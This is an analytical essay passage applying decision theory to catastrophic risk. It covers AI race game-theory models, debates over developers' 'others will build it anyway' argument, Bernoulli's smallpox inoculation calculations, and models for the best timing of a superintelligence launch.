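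Evidential decision theory ranks options by how likely each outcome is given the choice, so on a simple reading it implies that people in Fisher's world should give up smoking. Causal decision theory ranks options by what they would bring about. It implies that anyone who enjoys smoking should carry on, because quitting would remove a sign of their genes without changing them. Most people find the causal answer more sensible here. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that the genes presumably work by producing a craving. A person who notices the craving already has the evidence about their genes, and lighting a cigarette adds none, so the two theories give the same answer.

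The earlier formula for expected utility uses P(o given A), which makes it the evidential version if we read it literally. The causal version replaces that term with the probability that o would happen if the chooser did A. In ordinary choices the two probabilities are the same as long as the chooser takes account of everything they know. Crude statistics can still mislead, because if reckless developers are the most likely to go ahead, the disaster rate among those who did would overstate the risk of a careful developer doing the same. The harder cases involve a rival who thinks much as the chooser does.

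### When each side thinks it is the safer one

Suppose two laboratories can each build a dangerous system. Each puts the risk of its own system at 30% and the risk of the other's at 50%. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system settles the matter, so each laboratory expects a 40% risk. If neither builds, the risk is 5%. Either laboratory sees the choice like this:

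| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This one builds | 40% | 30% |
| This one holds back | 50% | 5% |

A laboratory that expects the other to build will build, because it prefers a 40% risk to a 50% risk. If both reason this way, each faces a 40% risk by its own estimate, when the risk would have been 5% if both had held back. At least one of them must also be wrong to think it is the safer one. The problem gets worse with more laboratories, because the one that most underestimates its own risk is likely to act first. This effect is known as the unilateralist's curse.

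If both laboratories build, neither can lower the risk by holding back alone, so joint building is a Nash equilibrium. Joint restraint is also an equilibrium, because a laboratory that expects the other to hold back faces a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does the same and 30% if it builds. Building is safer only if a laboratory thinks the other is more than about 71% likely to build. The threshold was 56% in the earlier case, where going ahead was certain to stop the rival.

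Now suppose the two laboratories have similar staff, the same information and the same habits of argument, and must decide on the same night without seeing each other's choice. Each starts out 80% confident that the other will build. A causal decision theorist keeps that probability at 80% whichever option the laboratory is considering, because its decision cannot influence the other's. On this view, holding back has a 41% risk and building has a 38% risk, so the laboratory should build.

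An evidential decision theorist treats the laboratory's own choice as evidence of what its near-twin has done. The probability that the twin has built might be 95% if the laboratory builds, but only 20% if it holds back. The risk is then 39.5% if the laboratory builds and 14% if it holds back, so on this view it should hold back. The causal answer could also change. A laboratory that noticed itself leaning towards restraint would have reason to lower its 80% estimate that the twin has built, and at 20% the causal calculation favours restraint too.

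None of this arises if the rival can see the choice and respond to it, because both theories count that ordinary kind of influence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) rest much of their case on it in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They accept that racing to build it might be warranted against an opponent who was certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

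Suppose, in the table above, that the other laboratory builds with probability 90% if this one races and 50% if this one visibly holds back. The risk is then 39% from racing and 27.5% from holding back. Someone who sees the rival already racing and assumes it would race just as hard either way will put the risk of holding back at 45.5% and choose to race. They have mistakenly used the rival's behaviour under one option to predict its behaviour under the other.

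Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that people who favour racing usually have a harsher game in mind, the prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so trust would not help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a rival view, put forward by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, that the race is a trust dilemma like the one in the table. On this view, racing carries such a high risk of war or loss of control that holding back is in each country's interest, provided the other does too.

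The game the players are in may depend on how large the danger is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the thresholds for a simple contest between players who are always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players get 59 points each, and two unsafe players get 68 each. When an unsafe player meets a safe one, the unsafe player gets 121.6 and the safe player gets 5.4. But unsafe players lose everything if disaster strikes. When the risk of disaster is below about 51%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. In between, both outcomes are equilibria.

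Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a race where two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low. When the danger is moderate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, with the leader pausing until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Pacing is the only equilibrium when the danger is high.

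On this account great danger restrains people, but Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both players equally whoever causes it. The harm cancels when a player compares deploying with waiting, as a shared danger did in the break-even formula. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't slow anyone down, but it does mean that more of the deployments they rush into aren't worth the risk.

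The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether holding back reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because a leader who pauses stops pushing the frontier further past what is safe. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a player who waits is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by the rival. Tan's result is therefore a warning about the last stage of a race between players who cannot trust each other, and weaker evidence about a stage when either side could still slow the whole field.

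### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams will give up to win. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

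A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability a team can have, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety.

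In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to a team than letting another team win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, so there is also an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n). If that value is more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

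Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. In the second case the most capable team always wins. If its lead over the runner-up is Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, which is just low enough that the runner-up would rather lose than cut corners any further. With µ set at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

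| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. Extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

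In the older model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible because teams in the older model choose their safety level once and never react to each other, so they gain nothing from being able to check whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace.

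In this model, a team has little hope of making a race safer by joining it. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 1, the equilibrium level of safety is 20% when nobody knows any team's capability. If one team insisted on complete safety and the other four carried on as before, the safe team would win about one race in 16,000. If it dropped out instead, and the others adjusted to having one fewer rival, the risk of disaster would fall from 80% to 75%.

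However, the result can't show that somebody will build the AI regardless, because the model assumes this. Even a team that takes every precaution stays in the race, and some team always wins, so nothing the teams choose can prevent the AI from being built.

### "If we do not, others will"

AI developers now use this argument openly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. They also note that OpenAI has opposed some regulation, arguing that it would hurt the United States in its race with China.

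Anthropic (2026) adopted the argument in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, released in February 2026. The previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now reasons that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In one published copy of the policy, Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

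The change replaces a limit on absolute risk with a comparison between options, which is the right kind of reasoning if every option is dangerous. It also makes the commitment much harder for outsiders to check, because they must judge what rivals would have done as well as how risky the model is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises the company wouldn't follow in practice. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, the change will have helped cause the behaviour Anthropic predicted from its rivals.

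Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a decision not to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that rushing would be reckless too. The point about authoritarian powers concerns the value of success more than the risk of ruin. In the worked case, declining had a 41% risk, so 41% was also the most risk worth taking if success was worth the same whoever achieved it. If the rival's success is worth only half as much as the chooser's, that limit rises to 61%. A strong enough dislike of the rival can therefore justify going ahead even if the chooser's project is more dangerous than the rival's. Enmity between teams has the same effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it drives the teams to cut corners.

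*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers behave, and is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Amodei says Anthropic can lower the risk for the whole industry by publishing safety techniques and setting an example that others have to match. In terms of the branches, he hopes to reduce the rival's 50% risk as well as offer a safer system of his own. His evidence is mostly experience. He says companies become more interested in a responsible practice when recruits turn them down and cite that practice as their reason for choosing Anthropic. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI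 safely.

He has a point about feasibility when there are many developers. If five rivals each had an independent 30% chance of going ahead, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. Persuading one of them to give up for good would lower that only to 76%.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much one company could reduce the risk by slowing down. In the model, three companies race at a pace that carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from an illustrative scenario rather than a measurement. Each company bears only a third of the danger its speed adds, but keeps the whole improvement in its chance of winning. If one company almost stops trying to make its models more capable, the other two slow down somewhat, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same slow pace, the risk falls to 6%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed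 a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before because the accord doesn't limit speed.

Most of the fall from 75% to 57%, which seems to show that one company's restraint isn't pointless, follows from Gan's assumption that each company produces a separate third of the danger. On that assumption, a company that slows down removes most of its share. If the danger instead comes from whichever system is finished first, as in the worked case, a careful company that drops out may remove none of it.

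"Others will do it anyway" can also mean only that they will do it eventually. Suppose the rival is certain to act, but only two years later, after safety research has cut its risk from 50% to 25%. Declining would then be safer than going ahead at 30%, even though the rival would still act. Amodei himself believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them, but he says today's models are a rich source of evidence.

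The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI methods, rejects the developers' argument altogether. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he complained that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing solutions, and say they are locked in a race. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter of October 8, Bengio (2026) describes two versions of the argument, that the United States must get ahead of China and that each American company must beat the rest because only it will use the technology morally. He replies that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

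If Bengio is right, the argument fails even if the rivals are very likely to act. When the chooser's risk is 50%, the same as the rival's, going ahead is worse than declining, which carries a 41% risk. Bengio asserts his point more than he demonstrates it, and companies surely differ in how careful they are. But each company is a poor judge of how careful it is, and the developers' argument depends on a large difference. In the worked example, the chooser's risk had to be at least nine percentage points below the rival's 50% for going ahead to be no worse than declining.

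Bengio also disputes the forecast about rivals. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, on colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own work as safely as they could. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He adds that Anthropic is winning the race it describes, which is a reason to want a second opinion on Amodei's forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Bengio isn't a neutral judge either, since he uses the letter to invite researchers to join efforts like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. He too doubts that governments will regulate in time, which makes rivals' restraint harder to count on.

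Competition can also raise the risk of the chooser's own project. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company, including the careful ones, to spend too little on safety because they have so much to lose by falling behind. The 30% in the worked case must therefore be the risk of a system built in a hurry. If hurrying raised that risk to 45%, declining would be safer, even if a rival were 80% likely to act.

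## One-off danger against danger that accumulates

Most decision-makers can wait instead of declining for good, and the danger of waiting depends on how long they wait. A laboratory that holds back this year can still build its system in two years, and a patient who turns down an operation in March can often have it in June. The comparisons so far have mostly treated declining as final and given it a single fixed risk.

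A one-off risk is one the chooser faces once, at the moment of acting, like the risk of dying on the operating table. An accumulating risk lasts as long as the situation does, like the risk of dying from an untreated disease. To compare the two, we need the hazard rate, which is the chance of ruin per unit of time, given survival so far.

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant h per year. If T years are divided into n short intervals, the chance of ruin in each is about hT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−hT), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power −hT.

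| Years | Survival at 0.1% a year | Survival at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 500 | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.005% |

A hazard of 1% a year adds up to the same danger as a one-off risk of 10% in about ten and a half years. At 0.1% a year, this takes about 105 years. If the hazard changes over time, hT becomes the sum of the hazard over the whole period.

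### The dispute over smallpox inoculation

Eighteenth-century doctors could inoculate a healthy person by putting matter from a smallpox sore into the skin. This usually caused a mild case and lifelong immunity, but it sometimes killed. Tröhler (2020) describes in *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies* how James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society, gathered results from doctors in the 1720s. Jurin concluded that inoculation killed about one person in 50, while natural smallpox killed one in seven or eight of those who caught it.

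Those figures favour inoculation, but they aren't the two probabilities needed to make the choice, because someone who refuses inoculation may not catch smallpox for years and may die of something else first.

Daniel Bernoulli, who had devised the 9,000-ducat lottery ticket example two decades earlier, tried to fill this gap in 1760. His memoir was translated into English as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004). He assumed that each year smallpox infects one in eight of the people who have never had it, and kills one in eight of those it infects. Someone who has never had smallpox therefore has a 1 in 64 chance, or about 1.6%, of dying from it each year.

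Bernoulli combined these assumptions with a table of deaths at each age and calculated a life expectancy at birth of 26 years and 7 months. Without smallpox, it would be 29 years and 9 months. If doctors inoculated every newborn and the procedure killed one in 200, it would be 29 years and 7 months. He also calculated that inoculating newborns would raise life expectancy as long as it killed fewer than 100 in 943, or about 10.6%. This break-even risk follows from the formula in the earlier sections, using the life expectancies with and without smallpox as the prizes.

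The limit is lower than one in eight, the death rate among people who catch smallpox. Bernoulli explained that people who die of natural smallpox get some years of life first, whereas a baby who dies of inoculation gets none.

The mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked this reasoning in November 1760. According to Tröhler, he argued that nobody would risk immediate death to gain an average of about two years at some unknown time in the future. Bernoulli's calculation might show what was good for the state, but it gave an individual no reason to take the risk.

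In *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities*, a set of letters dated 1768, d'Alembert denied that two prospects with the same expected value are interchangeable. He would prefer a one-in-two chance of 1,000 écus to a one-in-2,000 chance of a million, although each is worth 500 écus on average.

D'Alembert had a point about inoculation, because a person may reasonably care when a danger comes, and average life expectancy leaves that out. Still, he was an unreliable guide to probability. *Jean Le Rond d'Alembert on Probability and Statistics* describes his famous error of putting the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses at two thirds, when it is three quarters.

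On Bernoulli's figures, though, the danger of refusing came fairly soon. At a hazard of 1.6% a year, an uninoculated child would face a one-in-200 risk of dying from smallpox within about four months. In the tables in Bernoulli and Blower, 565 of 1,300 newborns reach the age of 25 when smallpox is present and 644 when it is absent. Most of the benefit would go to the 79 extra survivors, who would gain decades each, rather than adding a couple of years to the end of every life.

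The weak point was the assumption that smallpox was equally dangerous at every age. Bernoulli admitted that if children rarely caught it in their first year, parents should wait until their first birthday. Otherwise he wanted inoculation done early, because by the age of four and a half smallpox would already have killed half its eventual victims. Trembley, writing in 1796, thought the dispute had lasted so long because there were so few exact observations.

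Bernoulli had also given a public lecture in April 1760, *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, which shows how easily people can confuse the two kinds of danger. He pointed out that about 60 in every 20,000 four-year-olds died each month anyway, or one in 667 in any two weeks. A London hospital had lost one in 593 of its inoculated patients, so inoculation might have caused few or none of those deaths. The comparison is rough because the patients were of various ages.

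He suspected that English doctors had stopped inoculating newborns to protect the method's reputation, because many babies died of other causes and the public would have blamed the inoculation. The public tends to blame people who act for a one-off risk, but blames nobody in particular for deaths that accumulate during a delay.

In the same lecture, Bernoulli imagined fourteen diseases that together caused all deaths, each with an inoculation that killed one person in 100. Someone who received all fourteen inoculations would have a 13% chance of dying from them, since 0.99 to the power of 14 is about 0.87. The survivors would live without illness to the end of the natural human lifespan. He thought the inoculations were obviously worth the risk, because ordinary disease killed a quarter or more of all children in their first year alone.

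### When to stop waiting

Bernoulli's inoculation had a fixed risk, but many dangerous actions become safer over time as people learn how to do them. Bostrom cites a simple model of this, which Binder published in 2021. In the model, humanity faces a background hazard h and can at any time build a superintelligent AI, which either ends the danger for good or causes extinction. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome.

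Let x be the one-off risk of building the system, and suppose it falls at a rate r, so that x(t) = x0 × exp(−rt). Humanity must survive until time t and then succeed, so its overall chance is:

exp(−ht) × (1 − x(t))

Waiting slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is that a background disaster may come first, in a case where the system would have worked. This happens at the rate h × (1 − x). The benefit is that some attempts that would have failed now succeed, at the rate r × x. The best time to act comes when these are equal:

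h × (1 − x) = r × x, so x = h/(h + r)

With a hazard of 0.1% a year and a one-off risk that falls by about 10% a year, the right-hand side is about 1%. If the remaining one-off risk is 5%, waiting another year removes about half a percentage point of it and adds less than a tenth of a point from the hazard, so humanity should wait. If the remaining one-off risk is 0.5%, waiting another year removes about a twentieth of a point and adds twice that, so humanity should act.

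The total danger is larger than that final 1%. If the one-off risk starts at 50%, it takes about 39 years to fall to 1%, and the background hazard adds nearly four percentage points during that time. The overall chance of ruin is therefore about 5%, which is still far better than 50%.

The best stopping point depends only on the ratio of r, the rate at which safety improves, to h, the rate at which danger accumulates. It is 1% when the ratio is 100 and 9% when the ratio is 10.

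### A danger that never goes away

If the background hazard never falls below some minimum above zero, waiting forever makes catastrophe certain. So in Binder's model, any gamble that might end the danger is eventually worth taking, however bad the odds. The model also limits how long it makes sense to wait. If acting now has a 50% chance of success and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the limit is 693 years. The chance of surviving longer than that is below 50%, so even a perfectly safe attempt planned for later would have a lower overall chance of success than acting now.

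This argument fails if the hazard can shrink towards zero. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its current level each year. The yearly hazards then add up to about 10% over all future time, so humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving forever without gambling. If both paths lead to equally good futures, a gamble with a one-off risk above about 10% is never worth taking. If the hazard starts at 1% instead, the limit rises to about 63%.

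The hazard must decline fast enough, however. A hazard inversely proportional to the time elapsed also approaches zero, but its sum over time grows without limit, so ruin is still certain.

Thorstad's doubts that humanity's dangerous period will end soon therefore weaken the case for spending heavily to reduce this century's risk. But if the danger would otherwise be permanent, there is more reason to take a gamble that would remove it.

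Even with a constant hazard, the conclusion holds only if the good outcome is so valuable that nothing before it matters. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to survive another 1,000 years without gambling. A gamble with a 1% chance of securing 10,000 years, and extinction otherwise, gives an expected value of only 100 years. Because the hazard is constant, the comparison is the same every year, so the gamble is never worth taking.

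### Why sharing safety methods can backfire

Binder notes that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government threatened by nuclear war might estimate a 1% chance each year of its own destruction, while the chance of human extinction is 0.1%. If safety improves by 10% a year, under the rule the government should launch once the risk from launching falls to 9%, although humanity would do better if it waited until the risk reached 1%.

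As a result, publishing a safety technique can increase the total risk. Suppose a careful developer has reduced its system's risk to 2% and needs seven more years to reach 1%. The government's system has a 20% risk, and the government will launch it once the risk is below 9%, which would take eight years. If the developer keeps its methods secret, it launches first, and the total risk is about 1.7%. If it publishes a technique that cuts the government's risk to 8%, the government launches at once, and the total risk is 8%.

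This is a form of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more chances. It happens only when rivals are waiting because of the danger. If the careful developer needed 20 more years, the government would launch at 9% before the developer was ready, and publishing would reduce the risk slightly. If the government were going to launch at 20% regardless, publishing would clearly help. Sharing techniques to make the whole industry safer, as Amodei hopes to do, is therefore reasonable if rivals are racing anyway, but riskier if only fear of disaster is holding them back.

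### Now, later or never

Bostrom's limit of 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with never launching it, counting only the interests of people alive today. On that basis, even an immediate launch with a 90% risk of killing everyone looks worthwhile, since it offers 140 years of life on average instead of 40.

That comparison leaves out the option of launching later. If safety work reduced the risk by 10% a year, people could wait about 15 years and then launch at a risk of about 19%. Many would die of ordinary causes while waiting, but average life expectancy would still be about 800 years. A risk below 97% shows only that launching now is better than never launching. In this example, launching now would give up most of the possible gain.

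Bostrom's timing model covers all three options. As before, m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 2.5% and about 0.07%. Expected life from a launch at time t has two parts:

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m0 × t))/m0 + exp(−m0 × t) × (1 − x(t))/m1

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the years that success would bring. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best level of risk at launch, and from that the best delay:

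x = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

t = (1/r) × ln(x0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1))

If the second formula gives a negative delay, the launch should happen immediately.

If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%, which takes a little over nine years. Launching at once would give an average of 700 years of life, and waiting gives about 910. In the model, the chance of dying during the wait is 21%, but the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is still 64%, compared with 50% for launching at once.

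As m1 approaches zero, x approaches m0/(m0 + r), which is Binder's rule with the ordinary death rate as the hazard. Subtracting m1 accounts for the value of the years before the launch. When success would bring an almost endless life, those years hardly count, and people should care only about their chance of reaching that life. In this example Binder's rule also gives about 19%.

The difference between Binder's 1% and Bostrom's 19% therefore comes almost entirely from the yearly risk each assumes. Humanity's yearly chance of extinction may be 0.1%, but an individual's yearly chance of dying is much higher. People who want to live to see the benefits therefore have more reason to hurry than people who want humanity to get them eventually.

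The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. These are the formula's results for an initial risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If safety improves very slowly, launching early is usually best because waiting loses more lives than it saves. The wait is short if progress is very fast, since the work is soon done. But Bostrom notes that if the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves at all, the best choice is never to launch.

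### Impatience and a better life

Some people value benefits less the later they come, even apart from the chance of dying first. Bostrom models this with a yearly discount rate, which is the closest his model comes to d'Alembert's objection. At a rate of 3%, 1,400 expected years count as about 33, and 40 expected years count as about 18. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the chance of catastrophe is below 44%, instead of 97% without discounting.

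Discounting also lengthens the best delay in the worked case from 9.4 years to 11.3 and lowers the risk at launch to 15%. This is because it barely reduces the weight given to the risk of dying soon, but removes most of the weight given to the centuries that success would bring.

The effect reverses if success would also make life much better. If life after success is twice as good as life now, the best delay is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years at a 3% discount rate. An impatient person then has a reason to hurry, because each year of delay is another year of the worse life. Launching earlier raises the risk at launch to 25%.

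Even a wonderful future would not justify launching immediately at any risk. At a 3% discount rate, life ten times as good as now would shorten the delay to 4.1 years, and infinitely better life would still leave a delay of 3.6 years. A better future gives people more reason to launch, but also more reason to make sure the launch succeeds. Waiting for more safety does more harm than good once the risk falls below a certain level, and here that level can never rise above about 34%.

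### Progress that comes in stages

Bostrom expects safety research to progress moderately until someone has a system capable of superintelligence, then to speed up sharply once researchers can study that system. He divides the time after that point into a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the original moderate pace, and then a long period of very little improvement.

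The formula for the risk at launch shows why this favours a short pause. While the risk is falling by 70% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 2%, but once progress slows to 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 32%. Suppose a system starts with a 30% risk and the rapid progress lasts one year. By the end of that year the risk is 9%. Another year of waiting would reduce it by less than half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people would die of other causes, so the launch should come as soon as progress slows.

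A year of delay is therefore worth much more after the system exists than before. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to speed up development and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Another version adds safety tests and replaces the fixed launch date with a rule for responding to their results.

The plan works only if developers actually stop when they reach the harbour. Competition makes that doubtful, since developers who hurried to get there would have rivals close behind. If the leader is only a few months ahead, as Bostrom estimates, it could not pause for even a year without being overtaken. Speeding up would then lose the slow progress of the early years without securing the fast progress of the later ones.

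### How a pause can go wrong

The delay formula assumes that waiting reduces the risk at the expected rate. If a nine-year pause in the worked case reduced the risk by only 2% a year instead of 10%, the risk would still be about 41% at launch. Average life expectancy would be about 660 years, less than the 700 from launching immediately.

Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. A badly designed law might require paperwork that does nothing about the real danger. Work might move to secret projects or less careful countries, or from civilian laboratories to military ones if the law exempts national security. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, before anyone has had time to adapt to weaker systems. In each case the one-off risk would fall more slowly than planned, and might even rise.

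Other failures would make the waiting period more dangerous. A pause would leave people exposed to existing AI systems, and to other threats that better AI might have reduced. An economic slump could make countries more hostile to each other. They might also accuse one another of cheating on an agreement, or build an enforcement system so powerful that it leads to totalitarian rule.

A pause could also come too early, and people might then decide it had been pointless and refuse another when it would help. Or it could become permanent, and nobody would get the benefits. Bostrom suggests that this could happen without anyone intending it, because next year may always seem a better time to take a frightening step.

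Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do harm. If no disaster followed, the public might stop listening to the people who had warned of one. Supporters of AI might unite and push safety researchers aside, and some opponents might turn to violence. But Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign might also bring more money for safety research.

He doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, so the length of the list is little evidence of whether a pause would be a mistake. Several of them also couldn't happen together. For example, a pause too weak to stop secret projects is unlikely to create a worldwide tyranny.

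Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government ban could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, military control and permanence. An international ban with inspections might prevent secret military work, but if it succeeded everywhere, AI development could not continue anywhere.

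### If fewer people would die while waiting

The case for keeping the delay short depends on how many people would otherwise die before the launch, and the model overstates that number for the near future. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population, whereas the model assumes 2.5%.

Both figures can be consistent with an average of 40 years left to live, because most people alive today have a low risk of dying now and a much higher risk later. Assuming a constant rate moves many of those later deaths into the next few years. In the worked case, this assumption implies that 21% of people die during the nine-year wait, when the true figure would be closer to 7%. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a delay of about 19 years and a 6% risk at launch. The best delay for people alive today should be between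 nine and 19 years, since their death rate will rise as they age.

Death rates might also fall without superintelligence. Bostrom says that effective treatments for ageing could push the best launch date back considerably, even before they arrived, if people knew they were coming. If it became clear that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer AI and face less risk of dying than they would in ten years at today's rates.

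He also calculates the best pauses if the death rate dropped to 1 in 1,400 as soon as a launch became possible. At a 3% discount rate, they get longer, but not dramatically. People in this version have little risk of dying while they wait, but they are still impatient for a better life, and most of the safety progress comes early in the pause. At a 1.5% discount rate, some of the pauses become much longer.

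Readers of the paper objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. He does give reasons to expect no sudden change. New treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. AI just short of superintelligence might instead make life more dangerous, by helping people build weapons or by provoking a war, and the best pause would then be shorter.

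The objection still matters, because even a small chance of a breakthrough lowers the risk worth accepting. Suppose medicine has a 10% chance of giving people alive today 1,400 years without superintelligence, and otherwise they will have the usual 40. Never launching then gives them an average of 176 years, and the limit on the risk of an immediate launch falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance of a breakthrough is 30%, the limit is 68%. Bostrom accepts that the breakthrough might come from specialised AI systems, so people could wait for it without giving up AI altogether.

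## When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

Someone who is unsure how large a risk is can average the possible values, weighting each by its probability. Suppose an operation kills 10% of patients who carry one version of a gene and 90% of those who carry the other. The two versions are equally common, and no test can tell them apart. If 1,000 patients have the operation, about 50 with the first version and 450 with the second will die. A patient who must decide now therefore faces a 50% risk, the same as if the operation killed half of all patients whatever their genes.

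Each possible risk counts in proportion to its probability, as do the branches in which a rival acts or holds back. For a single choice that nobody can revise, two options with the same average risk and the same prize are equally good, however widely the possible risks are spread. This holds even for someone who dislikes risk, because both options lead to the same two outcomes with the same probabilities.

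Using the average risk works only if the prize does not vary with the risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and success is worth 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1, or 1.4. Multiplying the average chance of success by the average prize gives only 1.

### Whether averages mislead

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, argues that "means are misleading" in estimates of AI catastrophe. It uses a model by Joe Carlsmith in which six steps must all happen before an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. For example, safe systems must be harder to build than dangerous ones, and humans must fail to contain a dangerous one. For the essay, 42 people estimated the probability of each step, given the steps before it. Multiplying their pooled estimates gave an overall risk of 18.7%.

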